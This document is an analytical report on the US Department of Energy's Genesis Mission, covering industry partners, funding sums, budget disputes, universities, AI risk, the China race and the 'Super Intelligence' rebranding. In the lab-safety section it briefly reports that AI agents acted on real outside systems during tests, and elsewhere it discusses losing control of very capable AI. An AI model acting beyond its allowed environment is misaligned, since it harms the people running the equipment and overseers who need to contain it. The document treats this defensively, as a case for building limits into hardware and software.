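Measuring the productivity of research requires knowing what the research cost. The Genesis Mission's cost is hard to work out because the announced sums mix new money with money DOE already had, and cash with free use of companies' AI. Trump's order included no funding, so Gil has had to put the programme together largely from other people's budgets. At AEI he presented this as a strength, a way to "mobilize the entire capacity of capital, innovation, and scientific and engineering expertise".

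### What the companies supply

The six companies that Broadband Breakfast names as partners had all signed agreements with the Department of Energy by 18 December 2025, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). The other 18 signatories include Amazon's cloud business, Intel, Palantir and xAI.

| Company | What it supplies or has offered | What it probably gets |
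|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips for Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge | Sales, and a showcase for its AI chips |
| Nvidia | Chips for Equinox and Solstice at Argonne, plus computing resources and expertise | Sales, and scientists who write software for its chips |
| Google | $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits | Future customers for its models and cloud |
| Microsoft | No specific product or sum in DOE's announcement; it sells cloud computing and AI | Future customers |
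| OpenAI | Frontier models for laboratory researchers | Hard scientific problems on which to improve its models |
| Anthropic | Its AI, Claude, and engineers to build agents and connect Claude to instruments | Lessons for its own tools |

Google's figure comes from *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics. Companies charge for AI models by the token, a small unit of text. OpenAI made a vaguer offer, saying in a statement quoted by FedScoop that it wanted to "enable more researchers to use frontier AI models".

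The last column is mostly inference, because companies prefer to talk about what they are giving. Anthropic says it expects to learn from DOE how AI and human researchers can work together, and to use those lessons in developing its tools. Lockwood finds it unclear what companies gain by joining individual research proposals. A chip maker's benefit is easier to see, because a laboratory that builds its software around one company's chips will probably buy more of them.

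### What the agreements bind them to

The 24 agreements are memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to work together and don't usually oblige anyone to pay or deliver anything. DOE's announcement gives no sums, deadlines or deliverables. DOE describes the signatories as "interested in collaborating" and says some had only answered a request for information, while others already had projects with the laboratories. The only firm condition is that any products for the programme must be "architecture-agnostic", meaning not tied to one company's type of chip or system.

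Anthropic's description is just as tentative. The company says it "seeks to provide" Claude and a team of engineers, and refers to "potential future arrangements". Its earlier work with DOE was more concrete. It had developed a nuclear risk classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration and introduced Claude at Livermore. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, therefore somewhat overstated the agreements when he called them "24 new research partnerships".

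The Genesis Mission Consortium is a membership body. Joining it does not bring a contract, under which the government pays a company for something specific, such as a supercomputer, or a grant, under which it pays researchers to carry out a project they have proposed. The consortium's job is to find partners for members, publicise funding calls, arrange agreements and track the results, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). Members also run working groups on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics.

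RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, runs the consortium for DOE through a hub called TechWerx, under a Partnership Intermediary Agreement. This type of agreement lets a federal agency use an outside body to find and deal with partners, which is generally quicker than using the government's own procurement process.

Legal obligations begin with the research awards. Lockwood reports that companies joining a proposal for DOE's main funding call had to sign a legally binding "letter of commitment". Earlier calls asked only for letters of support, which were not binding. A company's promise to a particular team is therefore a much stronger commitment than its place on the list of 24.

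### Does the speed-up need the companies' computers?

Broadband Breakfast reports that the increase in speed "will only be possible" with the AI supercomputers of Silicon Valley's largest companies. The sentence is the reporter's, but Gil has made a similar argument. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, he has been particularly vocal about a gap in the government's own AI supercomputing.

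Taken literally, "only" is wrong, because neither the pennycress team nor the Oak Ridge fusion surrogate needed a company's data centre. The team did its fast analysis on Frontier, which belongs to DOE, and the surrogate makes its predictions on a single GPU. A timeline in slides from the Department of Energy (2026) also shows successors to all three of its big open-science supercomputers, alongside the AI machines it is getting through partnerships with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle. DOE will depend on companies to build these, as it always has, but it will be buying machines in the normal way rather than using Silicon Valley's own computers.

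The premise that DOE needs companies is much stronger for agents. Livermore's agents ran their simulations on a supercomputer, but the language model that planned the work came from OpenAI. DOE has no comparable model of its own. Training one would probably take far more than the 10,000 GPUs in Lux, although Solstice might be big enough if Argonne ever gets it.

A laboratory could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and DOE's cloud already offers some. In *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18*, Karthik Duraisamy of the University of Michigan describes a complaint raised among university and laboratory scientists in February that all the best open-weight models come from China, while relying on closed American ones would make results impossible to reproduce. The claim about reproducibility goes too far, because another team can rerun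 a simulation or repeat a measurement without knowing which model suggested it. But once a company has withdrawn the model, the team can't check whether the same agent would make the same choices again.

Credits for a commercial cloud could also shorten the queues at busy machines like Frontier. So the companies' computers are convenient for surrogates, but their models are nearly necessary for the best agents, at least for now.

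### The universities' part

At AEI, Gil said universities' job was to teach science and engineering students to use AI in research. The Department of Energy (DOE) had met university leaders about a week earlier, at the 18 February summit, which drew more than 400 people. DOE's *Genesis Mission University/Science Philanthropy Summit* (2026) summarises the discussions. DOE staff used AI tools to condense notes from dozens of discussion tables, so the summary may make the participants sound more united than they were.

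Participants thought the main obstacles to partnership were institutional rather than technical. Professors earn tenure mostly by publishing their own work, companies want products, and university lawyers are slow to agree who will own an invention. Participants repeatedly asked for standard agreements so that each project wouldn't start with a new negotiation. One model they praised, an institute run by the University of Illinois and IBM (Gil's old employer), minimizes ownership disputes by making its work open source.

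They also warned that partnerships fail when people form them only to meet a funding requirement. A month later DOE opened its main call for proposals, which by Lockwood's account essentially required an industry partner. The timing is awkward, though DOE had probably drafted the call before the warning.

The case for training people in both AI and a science rests on how agents fail. An agent can combine two incompatible approximations, an error that a chemist might notice but a student who knows only how to instruct the agent won't. Andrea Goldsmith, president of Stony Brook University, told the summit that students should use AI as "a tool and not a crutch", according to Agarwal in *Research Universities, DOE Kick Off Partnership to Accelerate Science Through AI*. Purdue University now requires all its undergraduates to have a working competence in AI.

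Duraisamy raises the harder problem that students may never learn to recognise when the AI is wrong if agents do the work, because scientists learn judgement slowly, by doing the work themselves. This is a serious difficulty for Gil's hope that scientists "native to this way of thinking" will lead the change. The obvious remedy is to make students do some of the work by hand before they use agents for it. But that would take up some of the time AI is supposed to save, and supervisors under pressure to double their output may be unwilling to allow it.

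DOE made its most direct contribution to training on 8 October, when it announced a graduate fellowship programme and $96 million for early-career researchers. Graham (2026) reported both, along with new project awards, in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. Fellowships, which had been on the agenda in February, can produce a group of specialists, but teaching every science student to work with AI is a far bigger job, and universities will probably have to pay for most of it.

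### Adding up the money

The largest sums are not the ones with the most new cash in them.

| Announced | Amount | Source | Is it new money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | Tax and spending law of July 2025, other DOE funds | Mostly no, since Congress had already provided it |
| March 2026 | $293 million call for proposals | DOE | Probably redirected from other research |
| July 2026 | Over $250 million in awards | DOE | No, these are the first awards from the March call |
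| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Mostly unclear, and partly dependent on future budgets |
| October 2026 | $159 million in larger awards | DOE | Unclear |
| November 2026 | $2.5 billion, including $800 million announced in July | Companies and other partners | New to the programme, but much of it in kind |

The $320 million came partly from what the administration calls the Working Families Tax Cut and partly from other DOE appropriations, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). Some of it went to new projects, such as the American Science Cloud. But Lockwood's breakdown also includes $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that dates from 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, an even older fusion experiment in San Diego. Lockwood concludes that DOE was "coloring all of its money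 as Genesis funding". "All" is an exaggeration, but DOE had certainly relabelled some of its spending on existing programmes.

The $293 million call of 17 March offered small Phase I grants and larger, multi-year Phase II awards. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil described the response as the largest in DOE's history, about two and a half times the next largest. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* reported that DOE chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, which is a success rate below 6 per cent.

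Gil told the AEI audience that "everybody's invited, everybody can participate". The number of applications shows that many scientists want to use AI, though it may also show how short of money they are. If each application took 100 hours to write, which is probably low for a team with several institutions, the applicants spent half a million hours on them, or roughly 280 years of full-time work. More than 94 per cent of the applications won nothing.

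The largest award, for AI in nuclear energy, is $60 million over three years, or about a fifth of the total, according to AIP's newsletter. That leaves an average of less than $1 million for each of the other 277 winners. According to the Department of Energy, the participating institutions include 142 universities and 157 companies, and DOE's own laboratories and nuclear weapons sites lead 87 of the projects.

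In October the Department of Energy (DOE) announced 12 more Phase II projects and six more in Phase I. Adding those to the earlier 278 gives 296, one fewer than the official total of 297. The 12 Phase II awards total $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. If none of that was in the July total, DOE has now promised over $400 million, well above the amount in the original call.

The $5 billion from other agencies needs more caution because it may not all be new money. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists research awards and funding opportunities among the agencies' contributions, but also datasets and research facilities. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs is contributing health records and genetic data that could be extremely valuable to medical researchers but already existed.

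The Defense Department, one of the largest contributors, said it was on track to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027, according to AIP's newsletter. Together, these would be nearly a third of the $5 billion, but most of the department's money would come from a year for which Congress had not yet passed a budget. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Kratsios also told lawmakers on the day of the announcement that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Giving AI a larger share of a smaller total would leave less for other research.

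Companies and other partners had pledged $800 million by July. The Department of Energy (2026) said this covered computing, cloud credits, AI models and expertise, as well as some direct funding. The total was $2.4 billion by 8 October, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026), and by late November it was $2.5 billion. Over the same months, the consortium grew from about 40 outside organisations to around 70, after the department opened it to universities.

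These contributions are real, but they aren't equivalent to cash. If a company donates credits with a list price of $40 million, and running the computers costs it $10 million, it gives up $10 million, or a little more if it could have sold the time. The benefit to science depends on how many of the credits researchers use and what they would otherwise have bought. A biologist who needs a technician can't use the credits to pay one.

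The Department of Energy also announced a $1 billion partnership with Japan, the programme's first foreign partner, in *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. But even if the agencies' $5 billion and the partners' $2.5 billion were all new money for a single year, they would be less than 1 per cent of the trillion dollars that Gil says America spends annually on research and development. To double the productivity of that trillion, the programme would have to change how people spend the other 99 per cent.

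### Whose research pays?

Physicists were worried before Trump signed the order. On 20 November 2025, DOE announced an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, and Cho reported in *Science* that it might be carved out of the Office of Science, which then had $8.2 billion a year for research ranging from biofuels to particle physics. In March 2026, DOE said it would merge its particle physics and nuclear physics divisions, citing "synergy" between them.

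The White House's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, gave them more reason to worry. It proposed cutting the Office of Science by 13 per cent while raising DOE's total budget by 2 per cent, APS News (2026) reported. Particle physics and nuclear physics would each lose 9 per cent, mostly from research rather than from running machines, according to AIP. The research budget in particle physics would fall by 17 per cent. The House of Representatives proposed smaller cuts to research, of 1 per cent in particle physics and 6 per cent in nuclear physics, AIP found.

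These figures are proposals, and they don't prove that Gil took money from physicists' existing grants to pay for AI. But there were reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission, and Gil disputed them in his November interview with Zhang.

Lockwood had made the accusation in March. As he understood it, DOE had taken the $293 million from the research budgets of its other programmes, relabelled it, and made the same programmes compete to get it back. He does not claim to be able to document this, but the budget figures make it plausible. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents universities, companies and laboratories, asked in a September letter for at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal 2028, which it said would be $1.6 billion more than in 2026. This implies a 2026 budget of about $8.4 billion, only about $200 million more than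 the year before. The whole increase would not have covered the $293 million call, even if inflation had been zero. Unless much of the money came from elsewhere in DOE or from unspent funds, other research must have lost funding.

The White House's 2027 request would cut the Office of Science's $8.4 billion budget by 13 per cent, or about $1.1 billion, and provide $1.2 billion for DOE's new AI and quantum office. Physicists could understandably see this as a transfer from one to the other. But AIP noted that DOE had announced no plans to move Office of Science programmes into the new office, so it may not have been a direct transfer.

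Some evidence supports Gil. In September DOE offered up to $400 million for basic research, including nuclear physics, in its regular annual call, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Up to $400 Million for Basic Research* (2026). Genesis awards can also go to physicists. The project to run particle accelerators with AI agents, for example, is accelerator research whichever budget funds it. Gil may therefore be right that the money has stayed in science, but a nuclear theorist with no use for AI would still have had less chance of getting any of it. To settle the matter, DOE would have to publish its research grants by field, before and after the programme began, with the Genesis awards shown separately.

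Many people who want to protect basic research also support the programme. The coalition wants Congress to fund both. Its first recommendation is more money for the physical sciences and other core fields, but the largest increase it lists is $600 million for national missions that include Genesis, compared with $400 million for foundational research. Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, similarly told Tech Policy Press that the programme should be part of a larger research portfolio and not a substitute for other agencies' work.

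### What Congress had decided by December

At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for the Genesis Mission. Both chambers had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum office, according to Wilkinson. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices. This is less than 40 per cent of the rejected request, although the two amounts don't cover exactly the same things.

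In the meantime, DOE and its laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires at midnight on 11 December. Lawmakers had less than two weeks after their Thanksgiving break to agree on a full budget. If they pass another stopgap instead, the programme will probably stay near its present level, because such laws normally continue existing spending and bar agencies from starting new projects.

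Gil is now open about the problem. He told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding" and that the programme could not succeed at the scale he wants "without Congress making it their own". In June he had told Axios that it needed larger appropriations for science and a bipartisan law to make it permanent. A law would matter because the programme rests on an executive order, which the next president could quickly revoke.

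The shortage could soon affect the scientists who won the first awards. For many of the July winners, DOE's six-month decision on whether to advance them to a larger Phase II grant will likely come in early 2027. At October's average of $13 million, the Senate's entire $467.8 million would pay for about 35 Phase II projects, with nothing left for computers, data or the platform.

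## Gil's answer to worries about AI risk, and his case for speed

Congress will be less willing to pay for the Genesis Mission if voters and scientists are afraid of AI. Gil seems to have addressed these fears only briefly at AEI. In Broadband Breakfast's paraphrase, he acknowledged that many people in the AI community worry about the risks of scaling up AI systems so fast, and predicted that progress in fusion or quantum computing would change their minds. The article then quotes his remark about young scientists who are "native to this way of thinking".

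The reporter, rather than Gil, may have linked the two. The article says young scientists will change "this perspective", but the reporter inserted those two words, and Gil could have been talking about older scientists' reluctance to use AI rather than fear of it. If the link is right, his argument is roughly as follows.

1. People worry about AI largely because they haven't seen what it can do for science.
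2. The Genesis Mission will produce advances in fusion or quantum computing that everyone can see.
3. People who see those advances will worry less.
4. Scientists who learn their trade with AI will spread the new attitude.

The weakest part of Gil's answer is his claim that people worry because they haven't seen the benefits. That may be true of much of the public, but many people in the AI community worry because they know better than anyone what these systems can do. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. A spectacular result in fusion would not ease that worry, and might add to it by suggesting that such systems are closer.

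The advances may also come too late. Gil's target dates are 2028 for a reliable quantum computer and the 2030s for commercial fusion, so AI systems would keep scaling up for years before people saw the proof. Quantum computing is also an odd choice for reassuring people, because a large, reliable quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects banks and governments.

Gil is probably right that young scientists will be more comfortable with AI. But people who use a tool every day also learn how it fails, as OpenAI's researchers did with their agents. Daily use should get rid of their vague fears but leave the specific ones, which are harder to answer.

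### Which worries a breakthrough could answer

Suppose the programme does produce a striking result in fusion. How much it would reassure people depends on what they were worried about.

| Worry | Would the result answer it? | What would answer it better |
|---|---|---|
| AI does little for science | Yes, if AI clearly made the difference | Comparisons with similar teams that had no AI |
| Most scientists will miss out | Not much, since one well-equipped team could produce it | Wider access to computers, data and money |
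| AI's results are unreliable | Only for that result | Repeated experiments and published error rates |
| Nobody will understand what AI discovers | No | Records of how the system reached its result, and scientists who can explain it |
| Someone will use AI to cause harm, for example with a dangerous virus | No | Checks on users, and limits on what the models will help with |
| People will lose control of very capable AI | No | Tests of how systems behave, and firm limits on what they can reach |

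People who worry about misuse often agree with Gil about the benefits. *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee by a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, began with the use of AI to solve health problems. But the same knowledge of how a virus infects cells can help one person design a vaccine and another design a more dangerous virus, and designing better vaccines doesn't prevent that misuse.

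### What Gil has said about safety elsewhere

Gil has better answers than the one in the article. He gave several to the House science committee on 10 December 2025. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter on congressional hearings, mostly paraphrases the questions and his replies. He said that laboratory experiments would test the AI models' predictions, and that expert scientists would choose the training data and supervise development. He also said that DOE would use a risk-management framework to decide which research should be open, proprietary or restricted. It would control access to AI models as it does to data, and would not share sensitive models.

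Experiments are a good but slow answer to the worry about unreliable results. They don't help with misuse, because an experiment can also confirm that a dangerous idea works. The risk framework could help a great deal, depending on who applies it and whether they can stop a project its funders like.

A congressman also asked about "unbounded" AI agents, and Gil replied that the Genesis Mission would not build unbounded or unsafe systems. The summary doesn't define "unbounded". In his written evidence for the same hearing, *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (2025), Gil promised "closed loops" that go from computing to the real world and back, getting faster each time, and "self-improving AI models". This is probably less alarming than it sounds, since the second phrase echoes the 2025 law that funds the work, and a model can improve itself in a fairly harmless way, by retraining on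 the latest measurements. But Gil doesn't discuss AI risk in the testimony or explain who would stop a loop that had gone wrong.

Gil could add that most of the models DOE is paying for are narrow. A surrogate model that predicts heat loss from a plasma has no goals and can't do anything else. The more serious risks come from agents built on the companies' most capable language models, and from models that could help someone engineer a pathogen.

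His call for everyone to take part can also be read as a safety measure. Sceptics who work on the platform could find its faults early, and DOE's laboratories could test AI for the whole country. *America's Next Discovery Engine*, the Special Competitive Studies Project's account of a summit it organised, describes the laboratories as trusted evaluators of AI, a job no company can do for itself. This is a strong argument for involving the laboratories, but a less convincing answer to critics, because DOE has so far offered them only the chance to apply for a grant, which gives them no say in how fast the programme goes or what it will not do. Letting more people in also makes it harder to keep out the few who would misuse the system.

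### What the order requires and what it leaves open

Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission has a good deal on security and very little on other kinds of safety.

| Subject | What DOE must do | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the platform | Follow rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity | How to weigh security against open science |
| Users | Set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" | Who qualifies, and what would disqualify someone |
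| Data and models | Apply strict access rules to outsiders, including on privacy and export control | What to do if a model reveals its sensitive training data |
| Robotic laboratories | Review equipment that AI could direct, and the standards it needs | What AI may do there without a person's approval |
| Dangerous research | Nothing specific | Which experiments to refuse |
| Misbehaviour by AI agents | Nothing specific | How to test, monitor and stop them |

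These provisions mainly protect American research from theft and spying. They would do much less to prevent harm to people from the research itself or from an approved user's AI agent. CSIS found a gap even on security, because the order mentions the tension with openness but offers no framework for managing it.

Dangerous biology is the most serious omission. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that the programme began before the government had finished its rules on biological research. In May 2025 Trump had ordered new policies on screening orders for synthetic DNA and on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. By December the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Agriculture had stopped funding some of this research, but the White House had not finished several of the replacement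 policies. Even complete rules would leave a gap, because they would apply most clearly to federally funded work, and a private company could take a federal AI model and do the laboratory work on its own.

DOE's restrictions on who can log in are a safeguard for now, because a few hundred known teams are much easier to watch than the general public. Gil wants DOE to open the platform, and the safeguard will weaken as it does.

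The administration has become more cautious about AI since the order. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes two June 2026 directives, an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum, as a shift towards a more "custodial" stance, though both still aim for faster adoption. The executive order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, acknowledges that advanced AI brings new national security problems as well as strength, a larger concession than Gil made in his written testimony.

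Agents with laboratory access need particular care. The automated workflows Gil described to the House committee can already trigger experiments, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. Several AI companies reported in 2026 that their agents had acted on real outside systems during tests, so a laboratory can't rely on instructions to keep an agent within its task, or on the agent to distinguish real equipment from simulated equipment. The limits must be built into the equipment and the software around it. For example, a furnace should have a maximum temperature that no command can override, and an agent's login should give access only to the machines needed for its task, even if the scientist it works for can use many more.

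### The "diffusion barrier"

At AEI, Gil used "diffusion barrier" to mean the difficulty that officials like him have in explaining AI for science to the people whose support they need to expand it. This is narrower than economists' use of "diffusion" for the spread of a technology after its invention. Gil connected the barrier with his claim that the use of AI in science is moving faster than people think.

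Gil is right about the pace in fields where most of the work happens on computers. Few people in February 2026 expected AI to do what it has since done in mathematics. Laboratories are changing much more slowly. At the SCSP summit, Dylan Qian of the company Medra said that the life sciences had taken 20 years to automate about 5 per cent of their instruments. Qian blamed a lack of data rather than the robots, because much of what a good experimenter knows is never published in a paper.

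Poor communication also can't explain why many scientists still lack AI tools. The thousands of teams that DOE turned down in its main call for proposals had evidently heard the message but lacked money.

Some people adopt AI slowly because they don't know what it can do. A grid engineer who has never heard of neural solvers needs a demonstration. But an engineer who has tried one, and won't let it run the grid because nobody knows how it would behave on an unfamiliar network, has a good reason to wait. GENCO's developers advise the same caution. More enthusiasm from Washington won't and shouldn't change that engineer's mind, but tests on unfamiliar networks might.

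Tenure rules and grant cycles can also cause delays that have nothing to do with ignorance or caution. A young professor may understand AI well but avoid building a shared dataset because it won't count towards tenure. Attendees at SCSP's summit heard that grants still run on cycles of several years, while research with AI can change direction in weeks. Gil seems to recognise this. When someone at the summit asked him what stood in the way, he said that even the most prestigious universities had not worked out how to bring AI into their research. This account is better than the one he gave at AEI because it identifies things that DOE and universities could change.

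Officials who call every delay a diffusion barrier may mistake a sound objection for a failure to understand. It would help to ask the people holding back what would change their minds. If they name specific evidence, DOE should try to supply it before pressing them to go faster.

### The race with China

Gil's main reason for hurrying is China. In his testimony he called it America's only peer competitor and said it was "racing ahead". Tech Policy Press reported that at CSIS in April 2026 he warned of "strategic surprise" from which a country might not recover, and said that time was the one luxury the United States did not have. He had told the House committee that the "one single failure mode" he saw was not moving fast enough, though he was answering a congressman's question about how a slow government could speed up.

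China is a serious competitor. CSIS finds that it matches the United States, and in some areas leads, in scientific publications, research facilities, the training of scientists and AI platforms for discovery. It is also advancing in batteries, nuclear energy and quantum computing. SCSP's *Escape Velocity* describes China's "AI+" initiative as a plan to spread AI through manufacturing and the rest of the physical economy. Three years ago China also set up a National Data Administration to organise and clean the state's data, work that DOE is finding slow. In April the head of a leading American fusion company warned that the United States was losing the race to China, according to Semafor's *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China* (2026).

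Some of these witnesses have a stake in the answer. Fusion companies want public money, and SCSP exists to strengthen America's position in technology. The witnesses also mostly describe China's effort, which doesn't establish how much AI has sped up Chinese science.

Gil's estimate of what is at stake is much harder to accept. He told the committee that if the United States failed to equip its laboratories and an adversary got there first, the adversary would be "1,000x better", not 10 per cent better. A thousandfold lead takes ten doublings, which would take China a century at the pace of DOE's own doubling goal, even if American science stood still. Gil may have meant a single capability, such as breaking a code or designing a material, where a breakthrough can open an enormous gap. In that case, his argument supports hurrying on a few projects with military uses, not on all 26 challenges.

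The gain from speed also depends on whether the loser can catch up. A country that could secretly read its rival's messages for a year might do permanent damage. If China built the first commercial fusion plant, American companies would lose sales and prestige, but they could still build their own, and knowing it was possible would help them.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects the image of a sprint. He argues that the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through its research and industry, more than to the one with the best frontier systems. This supports Gil on training scientists and sharing tools. It also weakens the case for rushing, because spreading a technology takes many years and people adopt it more readily if they have reason to trust it.

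A common objection to racing is that it makes both sides careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a safety review raises a country's chance of being first by 10 percentage points and adds a 2 per cent chance of an accident that harms both countries. A country will be tempted to skip the review if it values winning more than a fifth as much as it values avoiding the accident. But if both countries skip it, their advantages cancel out, and together they have added a nearly 4 per cent chance of an accident for no gain. The problem is real, since China could make the same argument about the United States that Gil makes about China.

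The objection has less force against the Genesis Mission than against the companies building the most powerful AI, because a faster simulation of a magnet is unlikely to hurt anyone. A month's safety review would add less than 1 per cent to a ten-year fusion project, which would lose far more time to construction. So Gil could accept strict reviews of the riskier projects, such as those involving pathogens or AI agents that control equipment, without giving up much speed.

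FedScoop's account of the hearing suggests Gil's priorities were different, at least in December 2025. Lawmakers asked about unbounded agents and about adversaries reverse-engineering DOE's models. Gil promised to do "a tremendous amount to protect what we're creating", but said success would depend on the country's ability to "execute and run faster".

### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

In an executive order of 29 September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Department of Energy followed the order when it announced its awards on 8 October, describing them as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI)" for science. Gil also used the term in his statement.

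The White House says the new name "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, as quoted by Giella. A fact sheet with the order adds that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Politico instead described the order as a politically motivated effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

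Dickey, a lawyer, explains in *AI by any other name?* that "Super Intelligence" covers exactly the systems that federal law already defines as AI. The definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions for goals set by people, so even a small surrogate model for a power grid now counts as "Super Intelligence." DOE hasn't managed to replace "AI" everywhere. Giella found it in half of the 12 project titles in the October announcement.

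The new name probably makes it harder for Gil to persuade people. In the AI community, "superintelligence" usually means a system that surpasses people at almost everything, which is what many of the critics he hoped to win over fear most. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban it. A voter who reads that DOE is connecting "Super Intelligence" to its laboratories could easily mistake a program that balances a power grid for the technology Sanders wants to ban.
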